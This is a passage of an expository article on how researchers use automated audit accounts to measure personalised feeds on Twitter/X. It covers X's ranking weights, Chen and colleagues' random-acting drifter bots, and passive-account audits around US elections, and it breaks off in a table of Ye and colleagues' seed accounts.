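# Automated accounts as instruments for measuring personalised feeds on social networks

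## What audit accounts are and what they are used to measure

An audit account, also called a sock puppet, is a social media account that researchers create and run with software to record what the platform shows it. The researchers choose which accounts it follows and set the rule for how it behaves afterwards. The software then logs in, scrolls and saves the posts that appear. Because the researchers know the account's whole history, they can set up two accounts that differ in one respect and compare their feeds. Most published experiments of this kind ran on Twitter, renamed X in 2023, and the field's vocabulary comes from there.

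Following an account on Twitter means subscribing to its posts. The account does not have to follow back, so a student can follow a senator without the senator following the student. Twitter calls the accounts a user follows "friends", even if they are strangers, and the accounts that follow the user "followers".

X offers its users two feeds. The chronological feed, under the "Following" tab, shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The ranked feed, under the "For You" tab, opens by default, and an algorithm chooses its posts and their order. The ranked feed mixes in-network posts, from accounts the user follows, with out-of-network posts, from accounts the user doesn't follow. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) put the out-of-network share of a typical ranked feed at about half in 2024, up from 37 percent the year before. They ran 120 audit accounts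 around that year's US presidential election. For accounts that followed news outlets and politicians, between 56 and 62 percent of posts were out-of-network, and for accounts that followed nobody, all of them were.

### How a ranked feed comes together

X (2026) describes the present system in the notes to its published code. When a user opens the feed, the system loads the list of accounts that the user follows and a record of what the user lately liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidates. Recent posts by followed accounts come straight from a store in memory. For out-of-network posts the system turns the user's history into a string of numbers, does the same for every post, and takes the posts whose numbers lie closest to the user's. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked accounts. For each post that is left, a neural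 network estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top, after some adjustments. X published the weights on 13 August 2026. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a report −234, and the score of an out-of-network post is multiplied by 0.75. Suppose the network predicts a 10 percent chance that a user will like a post, a 1 percent chance of a reply, a 1 percent chance of a repost and a 0.01 percent chance of a report. The like and the reply each add 0.05 to the score, although the like is ten times as likely. The total is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0234,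 or about 0.087, and about 0.065 if the post is out-of-network.

The weights multiply one viewer's predicted behaviour, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. In August, readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, so X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day.

An audit account can therefore influence its feed through its follows and its actions. If it never likes or shares anything, the system has little to work with besides the accounts it follows. If it does act, its likes change the next feed, which limits what it can like after that. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the main obstacle to auditing a personalised system. A tester can probe an ordinary classifier with a fixed set of inputs, but a personalised system's input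 is an account's whole history, and there are far too many possible histories to try them all.

### Why outsiders need accounts of their own

Platforms treat their ranking systems as trade secrets and rarely open them to outsiders. For years Twitter sold or gave researchers access to posts through its API, the interface other programs use to request data. But Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* that the API never supplied the ranked feed. Researchers could therefore download posts but couldn't tell which ones any user had seen.

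Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reported that the release included the code for training the models but neither the trained models nor the data, which Twitter could not share without violating its users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the system to learn why it had recommended a given post to a given person. The scoring weights were also missing from the code because engineers adjust them too often to keep them there, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

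X replaced that code with a new system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, had announced the release on 10 January and promised a new one every four weeks. The May version included a small pre-trained model that anyone can run. The August version added the working weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility and the code X uses to train and serve its ranking model. TechCrunch, in a report carried by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, put the codebase at 10 to 15 times its earlier size.

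X's weights are no longer secret, but its full model and data still are. Antipov reports that X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for outside experiments. The company keeps to itself the full model, with the parameters learned from the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, and the histories the model works on. Withholding the data matters because, as Narayanan judged in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

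Published weights also go out of date. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* read the 2023 formula as making a reply worth 27 reposts; in August 2026 a reply was worth five. Nobody outside X can yet confirm that the public code is the code that runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check this. An audit account doesn't depend on the published code, because it records the output of whatever is running that day.

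X's other new instrument, a settings page called "Under the Hood", gives users a file of the labels that X has put on their own posts and that may have limited their reach. This helps people who post, but it does not explain why a reader's feed looks the way it does. An audit account that never posts could not get the file, because X requires at least ten posts in the past month.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo audits of their systems, including their recommender systems. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) welcomed this requirement but warned that the act gave no concrete guidelines for carrying it out, so platforms could use friendly audits as cover. Independent researchers who run their own accounts can audit a platform without its cooperation.

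### Where audit accounts stand among kinds of audit

The word "audit" here comes more from field experiments on discrimination than from accounting. US government economists developed these experiments in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing. In a well-known version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under the names Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in the same way and set out five audit designs.

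| Kind of audit | What the researcher does | Main weakness, according to Sandvig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Reads the platform's algorithm | Code reveals little without the data it runs on, and spammers can read it too |
| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or has them share it | Without an experiment, causes stay unclear; people also misreport what they do |
| Scraping | Sends the platform repeated automated requests | No experiment here either, and a likely breach of the platform's terms |
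| Sock puppet | Runs programs that pose as users | Feeds the platform false data, with the same legal risk |
| Crowdsourced | Pays or recruits people to act as testers | Costs more, and testers who play a part still feed in false data |

The sock puppet audit is closest to the résumé experiment. The researcher decides which account gets which treatment, so differences in outcome can be attributed to the treatment, and software can run far more tests than hired actors could. The design can also be used to study subjects that people do not like to discuss with a surveyor, such as poverty or HIV status. But Sandvig and colleagues doubted that it would be workable in many important cases, because US law on unauthorised computer access might make it a crime to break a site's terms of service. They preferred the crowdsourced design, though they remarked that it was absurd that the law might forbid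 a program to act like a person but allow a person to act like a program.

Researchers went ahead with sock puppets anyway, and on a growing scale. Ye and colleagues ran 120 accounts in 2024, and Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120. Morosini and colleagues cite a court decision in Sandvig v. Barr to justify breaking X's terms. Sandvig, a plaintiff in that suit, was also first author on the 2014 proposal. The legal fear has receded, at least in the United States, but platforms can still lock or suspend the accounts. Researchers call the resulting loss of accounts or data attrition.

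### Total effect and ranking effect

Suppose one audit account starts by following a Democratic politician and another by following a Republican, and after two months their ranked feeds on X look very different. The ranking algorithm may have contributed to the difference, but this comparison alone cannot show whether it did. The accounts follow different people, who post different things, so the feeds would differ even if X showed every post in chronological order.

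Audit accounts can be used to measure two effects. The total effect of early connections is the full difference they make to what an account sees, including the first friends' posts, the further accounts it follows because of them, and anything ranking adds. The ranking effect is the difference between an account's ranked feed and what the same account would have seen without ranking. Researchers usually take its chronological feed as the unranked comparison.

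Some invented numbers show how the two relate. Say that right-leaning posts make up 20 percent of the first account's chronological feed and 26 percent of its ranked feed, and that the figures for the second account are 70 and 78 percent. The ranked feeds lie 52 points apart. Of these, 50 points were there already in the chronological feeds, and only 2 come from ranking, which moved one account by 6 points and the other by 8. In general, with R for the ranked and C for the chronological share and subscripts for the two accounts:

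R₂ − R₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + [(R₂ − C₂) − (R₁ − C₁)]

Someone who collected only the ranked feeds would report a gap of 52 points and could easily attribute all of it to the algorithm. They would also miss that the algorithm pushed both accounts to the right by a similar amount, because a shift common to both accounts cancels out when they are compared.

During the 2022 US midterm elections, Duskin and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds of 18 audit accounts in three groups, with left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning friends. The partisan make-up of an account's friends was the strongest predictor of the political slant of what it saw. Ranking added a small shift to the right in all three groups. The sample was small and the study predates Musk's changes to the platform, but it is plausible that friends matter more than ranking, and later work has found the same.

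The right quantity to measure depends on the question. A person who wants to know how following a few partisans on the first day will affect their feed needs the total effect. A regulator who suspects that a ranking system favours one party needs the ranking effect, often expressed as amplification, which is how much more often some content appears in the ranked feed than in a stated comparison feed. Amplification is hard to measure against a chronological feed because out-of-network posts do not appear there.

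The split is also less clean than the equation suggests. In the same study, half of the accounts found new friends through X's "Who to Follow" suggestions. An algorithm also produces those suggestions, and any slant they have carries over into the chronological feed, which is supposed to be free of algorithmic influence.

### Four decisions and four views

Anyone who builds an audit account has to decide whom it follows first (its seed accounts), how it behaves after that, at what pace, and what its profile shows to others. Ye and colleagues, for instance, had each partisan account follow ten news outlets and four politicians or party bodies, then do nothing else. Their software collected each account's feed four times a day, 2,000 to 3,000 posts in all, and gave the accounts random birthdates in the 1990s and random interests. Each of these choices may have changed the result. The rule for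 behaviour, or action model, is the most contested because it implies what kind of user the measurement is for.

Researchers have taken four positions on what kind of account to use. Chen and colleagues used accounts they called drifters, which acted at random and could not read, reasoning that an account with no preferences cannot be the source of a slant in its feed. Duskin's and Ye's groups use passive accounts, which follow others and read but never like, post, share or reply, so that no feedback loop between actions and ranking can start. Morosini and colleagues object that accounts on simple scripts behave unlike any real person, so they have a language model choose each action in the character of a persona, a fixed description of an imagined user. Others prefer to recruit real users and record what X shows them, because only real people bring real histories, though the researcher then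 gives up control over who those people are and what they have already seen.

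## The case for accounts that act at random

Observing real users is a poor way to measure what a social network does to people, because users' own tastes also affect what they see. If conservatives on Twitter see more false news than liberals, the cause could be Twitter, the people conservatives interact with there, or conservatives' own efforts to find such news. Age, race, income and ideology all influence what a person follows and shares, and a researcher who only observes users can't separate these influences from the network's. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, dealt with this problem by replacing real users with automated accounts that act at random.

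Chen and colleagues start with a set of accounts that all run the same program. The program picks its actions at random and cannot understand a post or tell a liberal from a conservative. The accounts differ only in the first account they follow. Because they have no preferences, any later difference between their feeds has to come from Twitter and from the other accounts on it, human or automated. The researchers call the sum of these influences "ecosystem bias".

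On this view, a drifter's own actions count as results. A person may retweet (repost) conservative posts to their followers because they agree with them, but a drifter chooses at random from the posts its surroundings make available. The design therefore measures the total effect of the first friend, including feedback.

### Fifteen drifters and five news accounts

Chen and colleagues ran 15 drifters from 10 July to 1 December 2019, in five groups of three. All the drifters in a group began by following the same news account. The five seed accounts ranged from left to right in AllSides' ratings of bias in American news outlets.

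They wanted outlets that were established, active and popular, both on Twitter at large and among users who shared the outlet's politics. To check popularity among like-minded users, they sampled accounts that had posted on 1 August 2019, removed likely bots and non-English accounts, and gave each remaining account a political score based on the links it shared. This left 4,884 accounts that had a score and followed at least one outlet on the AllSides list.

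| Group | Seed account | Followers, October 2020 | Share of politically similar users in the sample who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The Nation | 1.2 million | 20% |
| Centre-Left | The Washington Post | 16.4 million | 43% |
| Centre | USA Today | 4.1 million | 14% |
| Centre-Right | The Wall Street Journal | 18.1 million | 22% |
| Right | Breitbart News | 1.5 million | 61% |

These five accounts are popular but not the most popular in their groups, and Chen and colleagues say they did not maximise any single criterion. Five other left-wing outlets, including HuffPost, reached more of the left-leaning users than The Nation did. On the right, only One America News did better than Breitbart. Fox News had the most followers in their Centre-Right group but wasn't posting at the time. The check also came late, since the drifters were already running when the sampled users posted, and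 the follower counts date from almost a year after the experiment ended. In an earlier version of the paper, *Neutral Bots Reveal Political Bias on Social Media* (2020), the team justified the five mainly by their spread across the political spectrum.

Each drifter then followed ten more English-speaking accounts that the researchers drew at random, five from the accounts its seed followed and five from the seed's followers. A drifter therefore started with 11 friends, and the groups differed in more than the seed account.

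### How a drifter picks its next action

The program controlled the accounts through Twitter's API and stayed the same throughout. It made each account act 20 to 30 times a day, in irregular bursts and never between midnight and 7 a.m. The profiles carried the names and pictures of fictional robots, so that nobody would mistake them for people.

At each turn the program draws an action, then a source in which to look for a target, and then a target from that source. The table gives the probabilities from the paper's supplement. Chen and colleagues inferred them from a random sample of Twitter users.

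| Action | Probability | Sources and their probabilities once the program has drawn the action |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.35 | Home timeline 0.6; posts liked by friends 0.3; trending posts 0.1 |
| Follow | 0.25 | Friends of friends 0.5; authors in the home timeline 0.2; authors of posts liked by friends 0.2; own followers 0.1 |
| Tweet | 0.15 | Home timeline 0.4; trending posts 0.3; random quotations 0.3 |
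| Retweet | 0.10 | Home timeline 0.6; posts liked by friends 0.3; trending posts 0.1 |
| Unfollow | 0.10 | Own friends 1.0 |
| Reply | 0.05 | Posts that mention the drifter 1.0 |

The program gets the home timeline through the API and looks only at the latest 15 posts. For trending posts, it picks three topics at random from those trending in the United States and takes the top five posts on each. A tweet can be a quotation from an online collection, the copied text of a trending post, or a link to a post from the home timeline with a stock phrase in front, such as "Wow!" or "Maybe so." The program uses a chatbot library to generate replies.

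One of the Breitbart drifters might retweet a post as follows. The program draws "retweet", which happens one time in ten, and then draws "posts liked by friends" as the source, which happens three times in ten. It fetches the latest 15 posts from the home timeline and lists their authors, keeping at most ten. If nine different friends wrote the posts, the program looks up the three posts that each of them liked most recently. That makes 27 posts, less any that the drifter wrote itself. The program retweets one of these, chosen with equal probability, and then waits for a randomly drawn time before acting again.

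The program does not read the post at any step. But a Breitbart drifter's friends are likely to be conservatives, who tend to like conservative posts, so most of the 27 will probably lean right. The retweet then appears on the drifter's profile, where another conservative may see it and follow the drifter. If the program later draws "follow" and "own followers", the drifter may follow that person back, and the new friend's posts then enter its home timeline. Chen and colleagues rely on this kind of loop for the surroundings to influence the account.

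Extra rules on following and unfollowing keep the drifters from behaving like spam accounts. A drifter can follow someone new only while it has fewer friends than its number of followers plus 113, and it can unfollow only if it has at least 50 friends. If the program draws one of these actions when the rules forbid it, it performs the other. When a drifter unfollows, it chooses among its latest 200 friends and favours those it has followed longest. It can never drop the seed, its first friend, so the seed stays in the feed for the whole experiment even if the drifter unfollows the other ten.

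The limit on friends mattered a great deal. In the counts that Chen and colleagues published for 14 November, each of the 15 drifters had between 106 and 119 more friends than followers, so all of them had reached the limit or nearly so. The number of accounts a drifter followed therefore depended almost entirely on how many followed it, and a group that gained followers quickly also got a larger and more varied supply of posts.

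### Followers and neighbourhoods

By mid-November the average drifter had acted 3,345 times. The groups had acted about equally often, but their followings differed widely.

| Group | Average friends | Average followers | Followers of each drifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 209 | 98 | 53, 118, 124 |
| Centre-Left | 197 | 82 | 24, 73, 150 |
| Centre | 150 | 37 | 34, 38, 38 |
| Centre-Right | 254 | 143 | 87, 164, 177 |
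| Right | 303 | 194 | 145, 211, 225 |

Drifters that began with partisan outlets gained more followers than those that began with USA Today, and Right drifters gained them faster than Left drifters. Accounts were also more likely to follow back partisan drifters, especially Right ones.

The choice of seeds may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues found that a drifter's following correlated with its seed's popularity among like-minded users (0.52), but not with the seed's total number of followers. Breitbart, the seed for the Right drifters, reached 61 percent of the right-leaning users in the sample, while The Nation, the seed for the Left drifters, reached only 20 percent of the left-leaning ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a confounding factor. Because each group had only one seed, it is impossible to separate the effect of starting on the right from the effect of starting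 with Breitbart.

The team also measured how tightly knit the accounts around each drifter were. They drew 100 neighbours at random from a drifter's latest 200 friends and 200 followers and checked all 4,950 pairs for a follow in either direction. The share of pairs with such a link is the neighbourhood's density. Transitivity is how often two accounts linked to the same third account are also linked to each other. Chen and colleagues take high values of both as signs of an echo chamber, a close neighbourhood in which everyone sees much the same content.

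The Right drifters ended up in denser neighbourhoods than the Centre or Left drifters, meaning that the accounts around them followed one another more. The Left drifters' neighbourhoods had more triangles (sets of three accounts all linked to one another) than the Centre drifters', but the difference in density between the two was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The Right drifters' neighbourhoods also had more triangles than the Left drifters', though this gap mostly disappears after correcting for density.

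### Bot-like friends

Chen and colleagues used Botometer, a service that their university's Observatory on Social Media has run since 2014, to find out how many of the drifters' neighbours were automated. Botometer computes about a thousand features of an account, from its wording to the timing of its posts, and returns a score between 0 (like a human) and 1 (like a bot) (Elmas, 2026, *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*). The friends of partisan drifters, meaning the accounts they followed, scored higher than the friends of Centre drifters, and the friends of Right drifters scored slightly higher than the friends of Left drifters.

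This finding is the weakest, because Botometer makes many mistakes. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, concluded that most studies that rely on it unknowingly count many humans as bots, and bots as humans. In May 2019, two months before the drifters started, Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on people whose identity was beyond doubt. They reported in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) that it classed 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 17.7 percent of Reuters journalists as bots. It also classed 61 percent of the real bots in one collection as human. They then inspected by hand hundreds of accounts that Botometer-based studies had counted as social bots, and found no social bots among them.

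Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism applies only partly to Chen and colleagues, who compared average scores between groups instead of counting bots above some cut-off, the practice Gallwitz and Kreil attack hardest. Random mistakes would largely cancel out in such a comparison, but mistakes that fall more often on partisans would not. There is reason to suspect some of these, because Gallwitz and Kreil report that part of Botometer's training data labels accounts as bots for taking part in "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to raise their follower numbers. A drifter near such activists would follow back and be followed, and its friends would get high scores even if they were all people. The Right drifters' friends certainly looked more like the accounts that Botometer's trainers had called bots, but it is much less certain that more of them were bots.

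### Low-credibility links

Almost 15 percent of the links in the Right drifters' home timelines led to low-credibility sources, a clearly larger share than in any other group. Chen and colleagues judged credibility by website rather than by article. They merged lists from several earlier studies into one of 570 sites, including any site that at least one study had put in a relevant category. They removed Breitbart from the list because it was the Right drifters' seed and would have inflated that group's result.

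The 15 percent figure is striking, but it mixes false news with strong opinion. A site counted if one earlier study listed it as "hyperpartisan" or another listed it as "extreme Right" or "extreme Left". A neighbourhood full of strong conservative opinion would therefore score high even if the facts were mostly sound.

To explain the result, Chen and colleagues point to the accounts around the Right drifters, including automated ones that target conservative communities. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017), an earlier paper that Menczer co-wrote, makes this plausible. In its sample of accounts that had shared low-credibility articles, only 6 percent looked like bots, but they were responsible for 31 percent of all tweets linking to such articles. That estimate also relies on Botometer, but the 15 percent figure does not and would hold even if there were no bots.

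Chen and colleagues used Breitbart as their right-wing seed, although it appears on other researchers' lists of hyperpartisan sites. They admit that their finding might reflect Breitbart's low credibility as well as its politics. They kept it because it is one of the most popular conservative sources on Twitter, and a milder seed might represent active conservatives less well. That is a fair reason, but it would have been better to run a second right-wing seed alongside it.

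### Political drift and the CNN accident

Chen and colleagues scored the politics of posts from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) in two ways, by links and by hashtags. They scored links with a table of 19,000 news sites, whose scores come from the sharing habits of Twitter users registered to vote in the United States. They placed each hashtag on a line between #voteblue and #votered, according to the hashtags that appear alongside it. They set the zero point of both scales at the average of USA Today's tweets. Every day they scored the latest 50 posts in each drifter's home timeline and the latest 20 posts by the drifter itself.

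The Right drifters stayed on the conservative side, and their own posts grew more partisan. The Left drifters moved towards the centre. They saw more conservative content over the months and began to share it. Both methods showed the same pattern, which the researchers interpreted as a net pull to the right. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) grew 20 accounts from Senate candidates during the 2022 midterm elections. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, they likewise concluded that early follows shape many aspects of what a user later encounters.

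Two drifters crossed to the other side of the political spectrum. One Centre-Left drifter acquired many conservative neighbours and moved to the right. One Centre-Right drifter, which had started by following The Wall Street Journal, happened to follow CNN, became connected to mostly liberal accounts and moved to the left.

The CNN case supports the paper's main claim, that a single follow can matter a lot. But the program made this follow by chance along the way, and it outweighed the seed that the researchers had chosen. In a group of three, one such accident shifts the average by a third of the distance that the account travels. According to the supplement, the paths of single drifters diverged in several cases, and the starting point did not limit how much they could vary.

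Twitter also temporarily suspended two of the Right drifters in mid-November, and the team neglected to reactivate them before the experiment ended. The Right group's data for the last two weeks therefore come from one account.

### Neutral behaviour and real behaviour

Chen and colleagues designed their automated accounts, called drifters, to be "neutral, not necessarily realistic". The drifters like, follow and post with probabilities based on real users, but they choose what to like and whom to follow at random. People don't use Twitter this way; a reader of The Nation, for example, doesn't decide at random whether to share a Breitbart story.

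Whether acting at random is a defect depends on the claim one wants to support. The experiment with drifter accounts can show that an account may end up with a feed full of conservative content and false news without a taste for either. Chen and colleagues write that it is therefore unnecessary to attribute the vulnerability to individual users' characteristics. This holds up well as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't follow that real users' characteristics contribute little. A real conservative might avoid the sites that a drifter falls into, or might seek them out and see twice as many, and a drifter's record can't show which is more common. In Indiana University's *Social media platform bias*, Menczer says that what Twitter users see depends on the leaning of their earliest connections. The experiment established this only for users who share and follow at random.

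The program is "neutral" in that it ignores politics, but it doesn't ignore position in the network. Half of its follows go to friends of friends. It picks three of the drifter's friends and fetches the lists of accounts they follow, and an account on all three lists is three times as likely to be chosen as an account on only one. On a network where conservatives mostly follow conservatives, this rule will tend to keep an account near where it started. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that the segregation is in the network and they only detected it, but a different rule that also ignored politics might have detected less. The researchers wrote the rule themselves to imitate Twitter's friend suggestions, because the API limited what they could use.

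The experiment supports Chen and colleagues' claims about users better than their claims about the platform. They compared the home timeline with the posts of the drifters' friends and found no strong or consistent political slant, but the API did not supply the ranked feed. They state that the study could not evaluate personalised ranking, friend recommendations, account suspensions or advertisements. They were less careful in *Probing political bias on Twitter with drifter bots*, a short notice from their research centre, CNetS, where they wrote that the bias they found results from users' interactions and abuse "rather than platform algorithms". The drifters had little exposure to Twitter's algorithms, so the experiment can't rule those algorithms out as a source of bias.

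### Random sharing and the limit of 15

An account that shares posts without checking whether they are true will sometimes spread false ones. By mid-November the 15 drifters had posted or retweeted about 12,500 times and liked about 17,600 posts. Based on the action table, each Right drifter would have retweeted about 200 posts directly from its home timeline, where roughly one link in seven led to a low-credibility site. It would have linked to about 200 more after a short comment such as "Wow!" or "Maybe so." Each had only a couple of hundred followers, so the harm was probably slight, but it would grow with the number of accounts.

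Chen and colleagues warned that a large number of drifters could spread misinformation, reinforce echo chambers and boost malicious accounts, so they used 15 as a compromise between limiting harm and getting statistically significant results. Their university's ethics board approved the experiment and did not require them to inform the people the drifters interacted with.

Duskin and colleagues borrowed the idea of growing an account through the people its friends have in common, but did not let their accounts like or retweet as the drifters had. They argued that doing so in the weeks before an election could have made misleading claims about the vote more prominent, an outcome "antithetical to our work". They also thought that staying silent was more typical of users than the drifters' steady activity, since the less active three quarters of Twitter's users post a median of zero times per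 month.

Using so few accounts has its own drawback, as the CNN accident shows, and running more is now hard. Chen and colleagues asked how the results would change with more drifters and other seeds, and they had put their code and data online, in OSoMe's *DrifterBot*, so that others could find out. But the program needs Twitter's API, which each drifter account must authorise an app to use, and the analysis needs Botometer. Elmas reports that the public's use of Botometer fell to zero in early July 2023, as Twitter tightened access to the API, and that the tool returned in September 2024 but provides only past scores. The observatory archived the drifters' code in August 2023. Anyone who wanted to run 150 drifters today would probably have to write new software that operates a web browser as a person would, and find another way to judge which of the drifters' friends are bots.

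## The case for accounts that only follow and read

Chen and colleagues counted a drifter's likes and shares as part of the result. Other researchers exclude them by using passive accounts, which only follow and read. What a passive account sees depends almost entirely on whom it follows and on the platform. Duskin and colleagues and Ye and colleagues have argued for this design at the greatest length, and both teams tried it around a US election.

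### Reasons for doing nothing

The main argument for accounts that only follow and read is that liking posts can change the feed being measured. Suppose an audit account on X follows ten news outlets, and its ranked feed opens with an angry post about immigration. If the account likes the post, the system will predict that it will like similar ones and show it more of them. After a month the feed may be full of angry posts about immigration, and the researcher can't tell whether the system shows such posts to everyone or reacted to that one like. If the account never likes anything, the researcher can at least rule out likes as the cause.

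When an account only follows and reads, the recommender has only its follows to go on. Duskin and colleagues call what it chooses in that case the recommender's "priors". Ye and colleagues refer to baseline biases and warn that interactions can distort them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of how Twitter's algorithm affected the visibility of accounts, notes the same advantage of automated audits, that no user activity obscures the baseline.

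Both teams also worry about noise. Accounts that like posts will see different posts and react to them at different rates, and Ye and colleagues doubt that a researcher could standardise this across left-wing and right-wing accounts. The drifter that followed CNN by chance and changed political sides shows how much a single action can affect an account. In an experiment with 18 accounts, two or three such accidents could easily hide a small effect of ranking.

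Passive accounts also do less harm. Duskin and colleagues did not want their software to promote misleading claims about the vote, and Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid disturbing other users. Following an account adds one to its follower count, but 60 more followers make no real difference to Kamala Harris's account, which had 21 million.

The last argument is that passive accounts are realistic, because most people on Twitter hardly ever post. Duskin and colleagues cite a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, which found that the less active three quarters of users posted a median of zero times a month. That figure covers original posts, retweets and replies, but not likes. A person who never posts may still like twenty posts a day, and a ranking system learns from those likes. So the survey supports using accounts that don't post, but it doesn't show that most users give the system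 as little to learn from as a passive account does. The argument also fits poorly with the one about feedback, which is about having a clean measuring instrument and doesn't depend on the account resembling a typical user.

### Two early audits

Passive audits of Twitter go back at least to spring 2020, when two teams ran eight accounts each. Twitter's policies limited how many accounts researchers could create, so Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, looked for eight real users who could represent many others. They drew 10,000 accounts at random from the 20 million that followed members of Congress and grouped the public ones by the friends (accounts they followed) that they had in common. This gave four communities on the left and four on the right. From each community they picked the user whose friends overlapped most with everybody else's, and had one audit account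 follow the same people.

The software saved the first 50 posts of each account's ranked and chronological feeds every morning and evening for a month. The ranked feeds contained more than twice as many different authors as the chronological feeds. The ten most frequent authors supplied 21 percent of the posts in the ranked feeds and 45 percent in the chronological feeds. Posts with a link to another site made up under 20 percent of the ranked feeds, compared with 51 percent of the chronological feeds.

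Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing algorithmic bias on Twitter*, set up four pairs of accounts, with one account in each pair reading the personalised feed and the other the chronological one. Each account followed between 55 and 59 popular pro-science and anti-science accounts. The personalised feeds showed older and more popular posts, and they concentrated on fewer of the followed accounts. Bandy and Diakopoulos found that ranking spread attention more widely, but they counted every author in the feed, including strangers whose posts Twitter had added, while Bartley and colleagues looked at how evenly a feed treated the followed accounts. Ranking could well have both effects.

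### Eighteen accounts in the 2022 midterms

Duskin and colleagues chose five Senate races that forecasters expected to be close. The ten candidates, five Democrats and five Republicans, served as seed accounts, and two audit accounts followed each one. From September to November, each of the 20 audit accounts added up to twelve friends a day. At that rate, an account would have had several hundred friends by the time the recording began. One account in each pair followed people whom its friends had retweeted, and the other followed accounts suggested by Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature. Duskin and colleagues had compared these two methods in their earlier paper.

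From 2 to 25 November, each account logged in every morning and evening, and the software saved the first 50 posts from each of its two feeds, ranked and chronological. The team dropped two accounts because Twitter's restrictions on them left gaps in their data. The other 18 supplied 90,544 posts.

The team gave authors a score from −1 to +1 according to whom they retweeted. Authors who retweeted influential left-leaning accounts more than 80 percent of the time scored −1, and those who did the same for right-leaning accounts scored +1. Authors who retweeted both sides equally, or neither, scored 0. An audit account counted as left-leaning if its friends' scores averaged −0.5 or less, right-leaning if they averaged 0.5 or more, and neutral otherwise. Half the seeds were Democrats and half Republicans, but only five accounts ended up left-leaning and five right-leaning, with the other eight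 neutral.

Every account recorded both feeds, so each could serve as its own control. The team fitted a regression that allows for repeated readings from the same account. In Duskin and colleagues' appendix the result for the average author in a feed is:

score = −0.762 + 0.120·A + 0.686·N + 1.539·R − 0.011·A·N − 0.045·A·R

A is 1 for the ranked feed and 0 for the chronological feed. N is 1 for a neutral account, R is 1 for a right-leaning account, and both are 0 for a left-leaning account. Substituting these values gives the following scores, shown beside the average score of the accounts' friends.

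| Group | Accounts | Friends | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Shift from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 5 | −0.65 | −0.762 | −0.642 | +0.120 |
| Neutral | 8 | −0.04 | −0.076 | +0.033 | +0.109 |
| Right-leaning | 5 | +0.72 | +0.777 | +0.852 | +0.075 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning groups were 1.54 points apart in their chronological feeds and 1.49 points apart in their ranked feeds. Ranking moved every group about a tenth of a point to the right. It moved the left-leaning group most, which narrowed the gap slightly.

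Part of this result follows from the design. The team sorted the accounts by how partisan their friends were and then measured, on the same scale, how partisan the authors in their feeds were. A chronological feed contains only what friends post or retweet, so the groups were bound to differ there. The ranked feed is more informative because Twitter could fill it with posts by strangers, and the groups still differed almost as much.

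The shift to the right has several possible causes. The chronological feeds of the left-leaning accounts were further left than their friends' average, and ranking brought them back to about that average. Ranking also cut those accounts' election content from 30.5 to 24.9 percent of posts, and if apolitical posts replaced it, the score would move towards zero. Neither explanation works for the right-leaning accounts, whose ranked feeds moved further from zero. Still, a shift of 0.1 is small on a scale two points long.

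Among right-leaning accounts, 14 percent of chronological sessions and 28 percent of ranked sessions contained at least one post about a false or unproven election rumour. The team found no significant difference for the other two groups.

Twitter's ranked feeds contained hardly any links. Links to unreliable sites appeared in 92.5 percent of the right-leaning accounts' chronological sessions but in only 27 percent of their ranked ones. In roughly equal numbers of posts, those accounts' chronological feeds contained 2,394 links and their ranked feeds 270, and about 30 percent of the links were unreliable in both. The unreliable share of links was higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one for neutral accounts (20 percent against 11) and for left-leaning accounts (9 percent against 3.8), although the 9 percent figure rests on just 14 links. A researcher who counted only unreliable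 links would have concluded that ranking made the links in the feed more reliable, when it mostly removed links.

### 120 accounts before the 2024 election

Ye and colleagues gave each automated account a fixed list of accounts to follow. They kept the lists political because including the sports stars and musicians that real people follow might have made the result less clear. The software picked the news outlets at random from AllSides' ratings.

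| Group (30 accounts each) | News outlets | Politicians and party bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Seven centre-left, three left | Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, House Democrats, Senate Democrats |
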